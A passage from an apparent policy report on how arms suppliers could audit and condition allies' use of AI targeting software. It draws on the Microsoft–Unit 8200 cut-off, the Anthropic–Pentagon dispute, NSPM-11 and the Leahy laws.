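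The order supplements the arms transfer policy of the first Trump administration, which the president had reinstated in 2025. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the order reverses the usual priorities by putting commercial aims above strategic ones. Abramson and Klare (2026) point out in *New Trump Strategy Promotes U.S. Arms Industry* that the order does not mention human rights. It does not mention human judgment in targeting either.

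The order gave the Defense Department 90 days to develop clear criteria for which items need enhanced checks. It also told the State, Defense and Commerce departments to set up a group to coordinate their monitoring. Abramson and Klare interpret the group's main task as stopping diversion rather than abuse. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, presents the new criteria as a way to find "efficiencies" and reduce delays.

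The criteria appeared on May 13, six days after the deadline. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's memo, a military department that wants enhanced monitoring for an item must get a general, an admiral or a senior civilian to sign the request. The department must consider three dangers:

- An adversary could learn critical information about the weapon and erode an American military advantage.
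- An adversary could obtain the encryption inside it and compromise secure communications.
- Terrorists or insurgents could get hold of a weapon that is easy to carry and hide.

All three concern a weapon that reaches the wrong hands. A targeting program could qualify for enhanced monitoring because its algorithms are secret, but the inspectors would look for signs that someone had copied the program. They would have no reason to ask how long officers spent on each target.

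The memo leaves some room for a condition on human judgment. Officials can designate an item for enhanced monitoring in a single sale, for example to satisfy Congress. They can also make a sale conditional on extra controls at the buyer's expense, such as frequent testing or electronic monitoring. The standard terms of government sales already give the United States the right to verify how a buyer uses the weapons, so a willing administration could probably write an audit of AI targeting into a sale without a new law.

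Such an audit would have to test whether an ally was keeping to terms like those described earlier on caseload, evidence and refusal. Four kinds of check could establish much of this.

### Sampling the decision logs

The ally would number every decision in its targeting log and give the supplier the list of numbers. The supplier would pick some at random, and the ally would hand over the records for those decisions. An inspector could then see whether two qualified officers had approved each target, how long they took, and whether they opened separate evidence before deciding.

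The sample can be small. If a share *p* of approvals break the terms, the chance that a random sample of *n* records contains none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 2% of approvals break the terms, 150 records have about a 95% chance of including at least one. The same sample size works whether a war produces 5,000 logged decisions or 500,000.

The ally must not be able to rewrite the log after it learns which records the supplier wants. It could send the supplier a hash of the log each day. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different string. The hash does not reveal the log's contents, but if the ally later altered a record, the log would no longer match the hash. The hash would not expose an officer who entered false information in the first place.

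A strike might also be missing from the log, and existing inspections could help reveal this. If the yearly count is 40 missiles lower than the year before, the ally should have records of 40 launches, losses or transfers, and each launch against a target that the software proposed should have a log entry. For bombs and shells that nobody counts, an inspector could ask for the log entries that match strikes known from news reports or satellite images.

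The ally would refuse to reveal its informants, intercepted calls and current operations. It may also hold intelligence that another country shared on condition that nobody else see it. But most of the terms concern times, numbers and qualifications, which an inspector can check with the names and intelligence blacked out. A few inspectors with security clearance could read a small part of the sample in the ally's offices to see whether the evidence was relevant, and take away only a result for each case. A delay of 60 days would protect current operations, though a bad practice could continue for two months before anyone noticed.

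### Recording the software version

A hash can also identify software and reveal tampering, as a serial number and a seal do for a missile. The supplier and the ally would record the hash of each approved version, covering both the model's weights and its settings, and an inspector would recalculate it on a later visit. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the system, for example by retraining the model, lowering the confidence it needs before proposing a target, or removing a confirmation step.

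The ally would not want to hand over weights trained on its own drone footage, since they might reveal what its sensors can and cannot recognise. It could instead give the supplier a hash of the weights, which is enough to show that a version has changed. The ally could then test the new version at its own facility, where a supplier's engineer could attend but see only the error rates.

Getting a trustworthy hash is harder. A doctored computer could display the old hash, so the inspector would want to use her own equipment. But the ally could reasonably suspect that a foreign device plugged into its targeting network might steal data. Both sides could instead inspect a stand-alone computer, copy the software onto it, calculate the hash there and then destroy the drive.

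None of this would detect a second program running in another building. The inspectors would need the logs, where they might find strikes on targets that the approved software had never proposed.

### Reviewing strikes that harmed civilians

A review of harmful strikes could show whether the procedure works, while the other checks test only whether officers followed it. For example, two officers might check every target for half an hour, and the army might still hit the wrong house several times, each time because of an outdated address. The logs would look fine, and reviewers would find the fault only by comparing the strikes with what happened on the ground.

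An ally would be reluctant to open these cases, because the findings could expose its officers to prosecution and its government to claims for compensation. If it investigates alone, it can also choose convenient explanations. The Saudi-led coalition's own investigators, the Joint Incidents Assessment Team, had completed 219 investigations by March 2021. They presented 48 at press briefings and found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight. According to GAO, UN experts said the team often blamed a "technical error" without any apparent change in the coalition's procedures.

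A joint panel would be more credible. The supplier would choose the cases, drawing partly on reports by outside groups, and the ally would give panel members with clearance the log and the intelligence. To protect secrets, the panel could tell the two governments only the type of cause, such as old data, a software error or a rushed review, and what had to change. But the ally would know that neither government could promise to keep evidence of a war crime confidential.

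The panel should review a random sample of strikes rather than all of them. The State Department's process received 472 incidents in one submission and never caught up. Reviewing 30 strikes a quarter, at 100 hours each, would take about six full-time investigators.

The United States has been losing staff who could do this monitoring. Under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon set up a four-person office to help allies, and in 2024 it assessed the abilities of two partner countries. The Defense Department Inspector General (2026) published an evaluation of the plan in May 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in violation of federal law.

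### Joint exercises with planted errors

During a joint exercise, the supplier could run the false-nomination test described earlier. Its staff could plant an ambulance labelled as a military truck, a building whose occupants moved out last week, or a man who shares a name with a commander. They would run the test first at a normal pace and then at the pace of the first day of a war. If the reviewers caught 90% of the false nominations at 20 targets a shift and 50% at 100, the two sides would have good evidence for where to set the caseload limit.

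Since reviewers may take extra care in an exercise, a poor result is more informative than a good one. If they miss half the errors in an exercise, they are unlikely to do better in combat. A good result needs to be compared with the wartime logs. If reviewers took 12 minutes per target in the exercise and 40 seconds in the war, their exercise score is weak evidence of how well they reviewed targets in the war.

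Secrecy is a smaller problem here because the enemy, the terrain and the intelligence can all be fictional. The ally would still worry about revealing its rules for opening fire, and about a low score reaching its enemies or the press at home. The two armies could agree to share only the score for each type of error. They could also agree that the result would not affect any delivery until after further training and a second exercise.

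### Who should carry out the audit

Embassy staff are an awkward choice for this work because they must also maintain good relations with the buyer. A Pentagon official told GAO that staff might not report badly secured night vision devices for fear of disrupting the relationship. A report on rushed target approvals would be much more disruptive. GAO found a similar conflict in the Commerce Department's checks on firearms exports, where the same officials could promote sales to a distributor and later inspect it. Executive Order 14383 may worsen this conflict because it calls for officials to advocate more actively for arms sales.

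A supplier may also prefer not to learn that an ally has violated the conditions. Once the State Department has information that a substantial violation may have occurred, it must tell Congress, and a finding against the ally can block further sales. The Dutch minister in the F-35 case had a similar incentive. An agreement could therefore set audit dates in advance and require that the results go to a legislative committee as well as the defence ministry.

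The inspectors could come from an office with no part in sales, or from a third country that both sides trust. A third country would have less stake in the next contract, but the ally would have to share its secrets with one more government. The ally might accept the audit more readily if the supplier opened its own targeting logs to the same inspectors, though a large supplier would probably resist that as firmly as any recipient would.

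## Supplier control through software, data and services

If an audit shows that an ally's officers have stopped checking targets, the supplier cannot take back bombs it has already delivered. It has more options with AI targeting software, which depends on a continuing supply of new versions, data on enemy equipment, intelligence, and sometimes the computing power to run the model.

### What a supplier can withhold

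| What stops | What the ally loses | What the ally keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | Fixes, and the ability to recognise equipment the enemy has since introduced | The last version, which becomes less accurate over weeks or months |
| Mission data | Current libraries of enemy signals and vehicles | The old library and any data of its own |
| Intelligence feeds | New target locations from the supplier's satellites and sensors | Its own sources, and fixed targets it has already located |
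| A hosted model | The model itself, within hours | Its own copies of its data, and officers who can find targets without it |

An ally in a six-week war might barely notice that the supplier had stopped sending updates. In a longer war, the program would get worse at telling targets apart, and if officers were already approving whatever it proposed, more of its mistakes would become strikes. Withholding updates could endanger the civilians the condition was meant to protect. A supplier responding to careless review would do better to switch off the function that proposes targets than to let its performance degrade.

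A supplier that hosts the model can easily shut off an ally's targeting system. But losing the whole system during an attack could lead to allied deaths. Both governments know this, so the ally may not believe a threat to do it. The threat is more believable if the supplier would cut off only the target nominations and leave the maps, communications and missile warnings running.

### Access that expires

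Conditions on arms transfers usually rely on punishment. The supplier has to find a breach, agree internally that it matters and then act against the ally, which keeps what it received in the meantime. This process can be slow. For example, 23 possible violations had been pending at the State Department for more than three years.

The supplier can instead grant access that expires unless renewed. Suppose an ally's licence to use a hosted targeting model lasts 90 days. To renew it, the ally must send its total numbers of nominations, rejections and reviewers, plus the log entries inspectors sampled. If it sends nothing, access ends on day 90, and the supplier doesn't have to accuse it of anything or act to cut it off, as it would if it were ending access as a punishment.

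Renewal can also discourage officials from ignoring a suspected breach to avoid a quarrel with the ally. If they have to certify that the ally met its terms, they may hesitate to sign something that a later inquiry could prove false.

Requiring renewal can halve the penalty needed to deter a breach. In the earlier punishment example, a supplier that caught half of all breaches and acted on half of those needed a penalty more than four times the ally's gain. Under renewal, an ally that breaks the terms reveals the problem by reporting honestly or by not reporting at all, so the chance of detection is close to 1. Even if the supplier renews half of these licences anyway, the penalty only has to be more than twice the gain. If the ally forges its logs and the supplier catches half of the forgeries, but still renews half of the licences in those cases, the penalty must again be more than four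 times the gain.

Officials can also renew a licence without reading the file, just as an officer can approve a target without reading the evidence. If the supplier's reviewers were as overloaded as the State Department's civilian harm team, many compliant allies would see their licences lapse before anyone reviewed them. An agreement could avoid this by extending access automatically when an ally has filed complete records on time and its caseloads are within the limit. The supplier would still have to act to cut off an ally whose records appeared to be in order, but an ally that sent nothing would lose access by default.

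### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In the best-documented case of a supplier switching off an allied army's software, Microsoft acted on its own terms of service. Unit 8200 is Israel's signals intelligence unit, comparable to the US National Security Agency. In 2022 it began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The Guardian, +972 and Local Call revealed this on August 6, 2025. The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian report reprinted in the Irish Examiner.

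The surveillance archive had a link to targeting. The Associated Press had reported that the army used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, then cross-checked the results with its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. Value The Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* repeats that finding.

Microsoft (2025) had already interviewed dozens of employees and announced, in May 2025, that it had no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. The August article led to a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had never opened the ministry's files, because it promises customers privacy. The reviewers relied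 on financial statements, internal documents and messages, which showed that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

On September 25, Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services under a contract term that prohibits the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The same contract required human oversight of AI, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, but Microsoft did not cite that term as a reason for the cut-off. A breach of the oversight term would have been much harder to find in business records, because a bill lists thousands of terabytes of data but not the time an officer spends considering a target.

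The unit had apparently moved the data within days of the article, and intelligence sources told The Guardian that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Berger reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed everything up and lost no operational capability. They had an obvious reason to say so, and Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) expected a short-term drop in the efficiency of the analysis used to prepare strikes. But the cut-off came seven weeks after the article, which gave the unit time to prepare, so the effect was probably small.

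Microsoft did act against a major customer, under pressure from employees and investors, but outsiders detected the breach, and the customer could take its data elsewhere. Microsoft still supplies the ministry with other services. It has since begun to strengthen the reviews it conducts before signing national security contracts, and it plans to review periodically how its policies apply as projects change.

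### The Pentagon's review of Ukrainian strikes

In Ukraine, the United States came closer to refusing access by default. Unnamed officials told The Wall Street Journal that after President Trump took office in 2025, the Pentagon set up an approval process for Ukrainian strikes inside Russia with certain long-range missiles. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, developed the process, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the final say, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Pentagon has quietly barred Ukrainian long-range strikes in Russia with US missiles*. Arab News' *Pentagon restricts Ukraine's use of US missiles against Russia, WSJ reports* (2025) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the account.

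The approval process covered American ATACMS missiles and the British Storm Shadow, because Storm Shadow uses American targeting data. The United States could therefore restrict a weapon that another country had supplied. Officials approved no strikes until the authority to approve them moved to the top American general in Europe, according to To Vima's *U.S. Lifts Key Restriction on Ukraine's Use of Western Long-Range Missiles*, a reprint of the Journal's October report. Ukraine hit an explosives plant in Bryansk with a Storm Shadow in October.

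A Pentagon process had reportedly kept Ukraine from firing ATACMS into Russia since late spring. The US did not have to accuse Ukraine of anything or announce a suspension. On August 21, two days before the Wall Street Journal revealed the process, Trump criticised his predecessor for not letting Ukraine "fight back".

The same arrangement could protect human judgment. Before releasing data for a strike, an American officer could ask who had chosen the target, what evidence that person had seen and whether anyone had objected. But this would work only for scarce weapons. The officer would have time to ask these questions if the ally fired a few Storm Shadows a month, but not if it struck 425 targets a day, the rate in the Iran campaign. These checks would also move part of the decision to the supplier, and the ally's officers might check less carefully if they expected an American to catch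 their mistakes.

The reported purpose was diplomatic. The Pentagon held back strikes while the White House tried to bring Russia to peace talks, and the change in October coincided with a push to pressure Moscow. Senator Angus King suggested that the United States should have some control over targeting if it sent Tomahawk missiles, so that Ukraine would hit only military facilities and those supporting the assault. That condition would limit what Ukraine could strike, but Ukraine could meet it whether or not its officers chose targets carefully.

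Ukraine could still attack with weapons it built itself. Its drones kept hitting Russian oil refineries, and Worthy News' *Pentagon Secretly Restricts Ukraine's Use of U.S. Long-Range Missiles, WSJ Reports* mentions a Ukrainian-built cruise missile, the Flamingo. In August 2026 Britain agreed to share classified details of the British components in the SCALP, the French version of Storm Shadow, so that Ukraine could assemble the missile itself. Experts quoted in NPR's *U.K. will help Ukraine make long-range missiles by sharing classified tech information* did not expect working missiles soon. Once it had them, Ukraine might still need American data to aim them.

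### Anthropic's two limits

In 2026 the US government objected to a supplier's conditions on the government's own use of AI. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

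In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, and the sides traded draft contract language through the winter. On February 24, 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions.

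The government argues that a company that forbids a lawful use adds a restriction that no voter approved. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws that limit them. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints.

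Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He wrote that the company set limits because it knew how its models fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor.

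Anthropic's case is strong on autonomous weapons, because a supplier can state what its product can safely do without claiming to run the customer's operations, as a crane maker does when it states a maximum load. Its case is weaker on surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, but it also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and whether to change the law is a question for Congress. The company also described its limits on use as part of its founding purpose, which is a moral claim as well as a technical one.

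The word "veto" fits best when the buyer has no other supplier. According to Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, Claude was the first commercial large language model authorised for classified networks, so replacing it would take some work. But Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from.

Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic objected to particular operations. Freedberg writes that the company questioned the reported use of Claude to plan operations against Venezuela and Iran, but Amodei said it had never objected to a particular operation. This matters to commanders because they can plan around a fixed limit, but a supplier that objects case by case might withdraw its help in the middle of a campaign.

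### The supply-chain designation in court

On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth used two laws, as Anthropic explained in an appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. The designation stops defence contractors from using Anthropic's models on Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk.

The California court blocked one designation in March and issued its full ruling on it on August 27. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a hearing and misapplied the supply-chain law. The government had first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models, but it retreated from that claim, and the court found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The judge also noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating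 after the designation and told the company "we are very close here".

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the other designation, reasoning that one company's financial loss mattered less than keeping judges out of the supply of military AI during a war. On September 25, it rejected Anthropic's challenge to the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit on his authority, because balancing the risks of new technology was his responsibility (Krumins, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, and the case was still open in November.

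Neither court required the Pentagon to accept the two limits. The California judge wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, and Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals court that the government could decline to buy the model, as Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. The courts disagreed about how much further the government may go. For now, a company that insists on a human in lethal decisions risks losing work with other defence contractors as well as its own Pentagon contract.

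### NSPM-11's rules for vendors

The White House made the Pentagon's position general policy in June with NSPM-11, the memorandum that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded Project Maven, told Freedberg there was "absolutely no question" that it came from the Anthropic dispute.

Section 2(c) directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether government approval would permit all of these actions or only modifications.

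Section 3(b) of the White House policy requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the policy. This also covers the companies' work as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant waivers for pressing needs, but each waiver lasts at most a year, and they must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

A ban on remote shutdown does not clearly cover a limit that exists only in a contract. Anthropic's terms gave the company no means of preventing a strike, so a lawyer could argue that section 2(c) did not apply to those terms. Freedberg reads the memorandum more broadly, as an order to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Vendors that want Pentagon work will probably follow the broader reading to be safe and propose no restrictions.

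### Refusing terms as a buyer and setting them as a seller

The United States can refuse a vendor's terms and set terms for an ally without formally contradicting itself. NSPM-11 concerns companies and adversaries, and does not address conditions that one government sets for another. A government also has a better claim than a company to attach such conditions, because it answers to its voters for where its weapons go and has a duty under the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for them.

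But an ally can use the argument about democratic authority against American conditions. Its voters elected their own government, not officials in Washington. If an American company should not decide how the American military fights, the ally might ask why American officials should decide how its army fights. Its objection could even be stronger, because an American company has to obey American law, while the American government does not have to obey the ally's parliament.

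A supplier state can use the safety argument more easily. An American official could tell an ally that a model often misidentifies vehicles in snow, so two officers must check every winter target. That claim rests on test results and applies to anyone who uses the model. Amodei made essentially the same argument to the Pentagon, and Hegseth called it "understandable" before rejecting the limits.

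The ally could also copy section 2(c) into its own procurement rules, replacing the American government with its own. That would give vendors another reason to build products without a remote switch. If the Pentagon's version has no switch, the export version may not have one either, unless Washington asks for it. A supplier state that wants to control an ally's access through software may need a company to build something it forbids for its own forces.

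### Why allies resist depending on a switch

Allies also worry that a supplier will use its control for reasons unrelated to the agreed condition. Ukraine lost the use of missiles during an attempt to start peace talks. In June 2026, every user of two Anthropic models, including any allied forces, lost access because of a dispute over hacking safeguards. An ally that accepts an off switch to protect human judgment has no guarantee that the next administration will use it only for that purpose.

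Berger warns that if companies cut off security agencies more often, those agencies may stop relying on private firms, especially foreign ones. *Pentagon Blocks Ukraine Strikes*, an episode of the podcast Arms Control Wonk, similarly concludes that allied governments should build their own targeting capabilities.

Israel had tried to limit the risk by contract years before Microsoft acted. In 2021 it signed a $1.2 billion cloud agreement with Google and Amazon, known as Project Nimbus. According to leaked documents described in *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a +972 investigation reprinted by The Wire, the agreement prohibits the companies from restricting Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service. If the account is right, a company that enforced those terms by restricting Israel's use would face legal action and heavy financial penalties. Google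 declined to say which demands it had accepted, and Israel's finance ministry would not discuss the terms of the agreement.

A supplier state could make its control easier for an ally to accept by limiting it in advance. The agreement could list the only grounds for ending access, such as missing logs or a failed test, and let a third country that both sides trust decide whether those grounds apply. It could also guarantee that the ally keeps its own data and that the supplier will never switch off air defence or communications.

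These assurances also weaken the penalty. A 30-day notice period would let an honest ally train more reviewers or repair its logs, but a dishonest one could use it to move its targeting to a different system. Unit 8200 apparently needed only a few days to move its archive.

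## Security assistance conditions and the Leahy laws

The Leahy laws, two American statutes named after Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont, require the US government to stop aiding a foreign military or police unit once the government has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. On paper, officials have no discretion over this, whereas a government that can switch off an ally's software can choose not to. The laws come closer than any other American rule to cutting off aid to a unit because of how it approves targets.

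### What the two laws require

The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) traces both laws to conditions that Leahy attached to spending bills in the 1990s. The State Department applies one, which covers aid under the main foreign assistance and arms export statutes. The other covers training, equipment and other help that the Defense Department pays for.

The phrase "gross violation of human rights" draws on an older statute, whose list includes torture, prolonged detention without charge, secret abduction and "other flagrant denial of the right to life, liberty, or security of person". In practice, officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting with official authority, though they may decide other acts qualify.

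"Credible information" is a low standard, and the evidence does not have to be good enough for a court. Congress has defined it for the State Department's law as information that "supports a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred". Charles Blaha, who directed the State Department's vetting office for seven and a half years, explains in Just Security's *Israel and the Leahy Law* that the standard is deliberately low because victims and witnesses are hard to reach and governments cover up misconduct.

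The Leahy laws apply to individual units rather than to a country's whole army. If an ally nominates an artillery lieutenant for a training course, for example, staff at the US embassy check both the lieutenant and the lieutenant's battalion for consular, political, security and human rights problems. In most cases, analysts in Washington then do their own check. If they find credible information that members of the battalion tortured prisoners, the whole battalion loses American aid, including the lieutenant's place on the course, but other battalions can still receive aid.

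Under the State Department's law, aid can resume if the foreign government "is taking effective steps" to bring the offenders to justice. The Defense Department's law requires "all necessary corrective steps", but it has exceptions for disaster relief and national security emergencies, and the defence secretary can waive it in "extraordinary circumstances". The State Department's law has no waiver. Blaha says most governments never do enough for a unit to regain its aid.

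### Purchases and untraceable aid

The executive branch interprets "assistance" as help that Congress has funded. Under that interpretation, neither law applies to weapons that a country buys with its own money, whether from the US government or from a company. The laws cover Foreign Military Financing, the grants that allies spend on American weapons. A targeting program would therefore come under the State Department's law if the ally bought it with an American grant, but not with its own money.

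The Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Closing a Leahy Law Loophole* (2023) argues that excluding most sales from the laws goes against Leahy's stated intent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Leahy Laws Bar Military Aid to Human Rights Violators* notes that the laws also don't cover CIA covert action.

Some aid is hard to trace to a particular military unit. When the United States sends a defence ministry 50,000 artillery shells, it may not know which units will fire them, and for years the State Department did not vet the eventual users of such shipments. Egypt and Israel accounted for $4.6 billion of this untraceable aid, by the center's count.

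Congress amended the State Department's Leahy law in 2022 to address aid that cannot be traced to specific units. The department must now regularly give the recipient government a list of ineligible units, and it may provide such aid only if that government has agreed in writing to keep it from those units. By February 2023 the department had published 12 of these agreements, including ones with Israel, Ukraine, Greece and Estonia.

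The amendment relies on the recipient to enforce the ban. American inspectors do not track ordinary shells to the units that fire them, and the center urged the State Department to set up a way to check that governments keep their word. Software would make this harder, because a banned battalion may already have access to a targeting program on a shared network, whereas a ministry would have to send it shells.

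### How many units lose aid

Blaha's office vetted about 200,000 cases a year. Blaha says the office barred aid to thousands of units worldwide, including some in Turkey, a NATO ally (Informed Comment, 2025). This is good evidence that cutting off aid based on a unit's conduct can work as an administrative routine, even against an ally.

The public can see only a small part of this record. Keith and Uppal (2025), of the advocacy group Human Rights First, counted 113 units that the State Department had named. Many were local police stations in Central America and the Caribbean. The latest list they found covered 2022, and the Defense Department does not have to publish one.

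The list of formally rejected units is short partly because officials often suspend a unit when they disagree about it. A suspended unit gets no aid, but the department does not have to disclose its name, even to Congress. Suspension protects against abuse in the short run, but the lack of disclosure makes it hard for outsiders to tell how consistently officials apply the law.

The Leahy laws sometimes fail to stop aid to units implicated in abuses. A unit of the Philippine armed forces reportedly received American aid in 2019, four years after a fact-finding mission documented its part in abuses against indigenous communities.

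Vetting has probably become harder since then. The department has closed an online portal, opened in 2022, where anyone could report abuses by foreign forces, according to Newser's *Feds Shut Down Tip Line for Foreign Military Abuses*. The closure coincided with layoffs and cuts to human rights offices under Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Intercept (2025) reported that the future of the vetting office was unclear.

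### The dispute over Israel

Israel has historically received more American security aid than any other country, about $3 billion a year. According to GAO, by February 2025 the State Department's reviews of untraceable aid had made 11 units ineligible in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel.

Critics blame a special process, the Israel Leahy Vetting Forum, which first met in 2020. According to Blaha, officials meet in person to discuss an allegation and send Israel's government a formal request for information, which can take months to draft and deliver. Israel often takes up to three more months to reply, and the officials then meet again. Only the deputy secretary of state, the department's second-ranking official, can declare a unit ineligible. For every other country, specialists decide, and none of the 200,000 annual cases went above Blaha's level.

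The State Department says it holds Israel to the same standard as other countries. In 2024 it found that Israeli units had committed gross violations of human rights (Kelemen, 2024, *The U.S. hasn't stopped aid for Israeli troops*). It decided that Israel had dealt adequately with four of them. The incidents were years old, and none had happened in Gaza.

The fifth case concerned the Netzah Yehuda battalion. In January 2022 its soldiers detained Omar Asad, a 78-year-old Palestinian American, bound and gagged him, and left him on the ground at a construction site, where he died of a heart attack. Israel dismissed two officers and reprimanded the battalion's commander but charged no one. The department let the battalion keep its aid while the two governments discussed "a path to effective remediation", and later found that Israel had done enough to remedy this case too.

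In the department's favour, the law lets a unit keep its aid if its government acts against the offenders, and Israel had taken some action in all five cases. In one, however, the punishment for an extrajudicial killing was three months of community service. Blaha argues that officials would have rejected such light penalties from any other country.

The State Department's inspector general has since supported the critics on the process. A classified September 2025 report found that reviews of Israeli units involve more senior officials and take longer than reviews of other countries' units, according to Washington Post reporting quoted by 11 senators in a letter released by Senator Van Hollen's office (2025). The report also found "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza, which the department would need "multiple years" to review.

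The senators asked for the same process for every country. They also pointed out that a gross violation counts whether or not the unit used an American weapon, so officials need not wait to identify the weapon.

In October 2026 the legal publication Lawfare obtained the inspector general's report. McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, puts the backlog of allegations against Israeli units at more than 12 years. Blaha (2026), in *Inspector General Report Shows State Department’s Unlawful “Israel Exception”*, treats the findings as further evidence that the State Department has broken the law.

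The department has not reviewed these allegations, so their number does not show how many units committed violations. But a unit could fight several wars in 12 years, and a cut-off that late would have little influence on how it fights them.

### Lawsuits over the Leahy laws

In December 2024, Palestinians in Gaza and American relatives sued the State Department over its treatment of Israel under the Leahy law, with advice from former officials and people who had helped write the law (Fortune, 2024). The advocacy group DAWN helped file the case, and its director argues in Just Security's *Why Palestinian Families Are Suing the State Department* that the department has created an illegal exception for Israel.

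Chappell (2024), in *Why Courts Don’t Enforce Arms Transfer Restrictions Under U.S. Law*, finds that courts usually dismiss lawsuits over these restrictions without deciding whether the government broke the law. To sue, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury, trace it to the government's conduct and show that a ruling would probably remedy it. A Nigerian separatist group cited the Leahy law to challenge the sale of 12 attack aircraft to Nigeria, but its case failed because the court would not guess how Nigeria's government would use them.

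Courts also refuse to decide "political questions", which they think the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. In *Abusharar v. Hagel* (2014), a Palestinian American asked a court to enforce the Leahy law after Israeli forces destroyed the plaintiff's family home, killing dozens of relatives. The judge said the case would require the court to determine American foreign policy. A suit under the Genocide Convention over aid to Israel also failed on appeal, according to JURIST's *US court dismisses appeal challenging military and financial aid for Israel* (2024).

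The Dutch Supreme Court, by contrast, made a minister apply the mandatory export test to F-35 parts. An American plaintiff complaining of careless AI targeting would face the obstacles in Chappell's cases and would also have trouble proving carelessness, because survivors of a strike don't know how long an officer looked at the file.

### National Security Memorandum 20 and the civilian-harm guidance

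President Biden added conditions by executive action in February 2024. His National Security Memorandum 20 required countries that received certain American weapons to promise in writing to use the weapons in accordance with international humanitarian law and not to arbitrarily block American-backed humanitarian aid. The State Department then had to judge whether each promise was credible.

Seven countries in active conflict had to provide assurances first, and in May 2024 the State Department reported to Congress that all seven, including Israel, had given credible ones. The same report said it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with its obligations, and that Israel had not shared complete information. The department did not reach firm conclusions about specific incidents, so deliveries could continue. According to The Intercept (2024),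 the US intelligence community saw "no direct indication of Israel intentionally targeting civilians" but thought Israel could do more to avoid harming them.

GAO later counted 67 assurances. The department had accepted 66 and was still considering the last one when President Trump rescinded the memorandum on February 21, 2025. The department had not paused any transfers because of the memorandum.

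A month later the administration also withdrew Biden's 2023 arms transfer policy, which had ruled out a transfer if the recipient would "more likely than not" use the weapons for serious violations. The 2018 policy that replaced it requires "actual knowledge" at the time of approval. The stricter policy had not stopped any transfers either, but the change matters for AI targeting because an official who reads that an ally approves each target in 20 seconds might conclude that violations are likely, yet would rarely know that they will happen.

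The Civilian Harm Incident Response Guidance was in use from August 2023. The process received 634 reports and completed no response, and by April 2025 only nine cases had got past the first stage. The guidance suited AI errors better than the Leahy laws do because its definition of civilian harm included unintended harm. A review under the guidance could also have led to a cut-off of assistance under the Leahy laws.

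The State Department has since dropped the guidance, partly because no statute required it. The Leahy laws are still in force because they are statutes. A lasting condition on AI targeting would also need to be a statute, though Israel's case shows that officials can leave a statute unenforced.

### Rushed target approvals under the present wording

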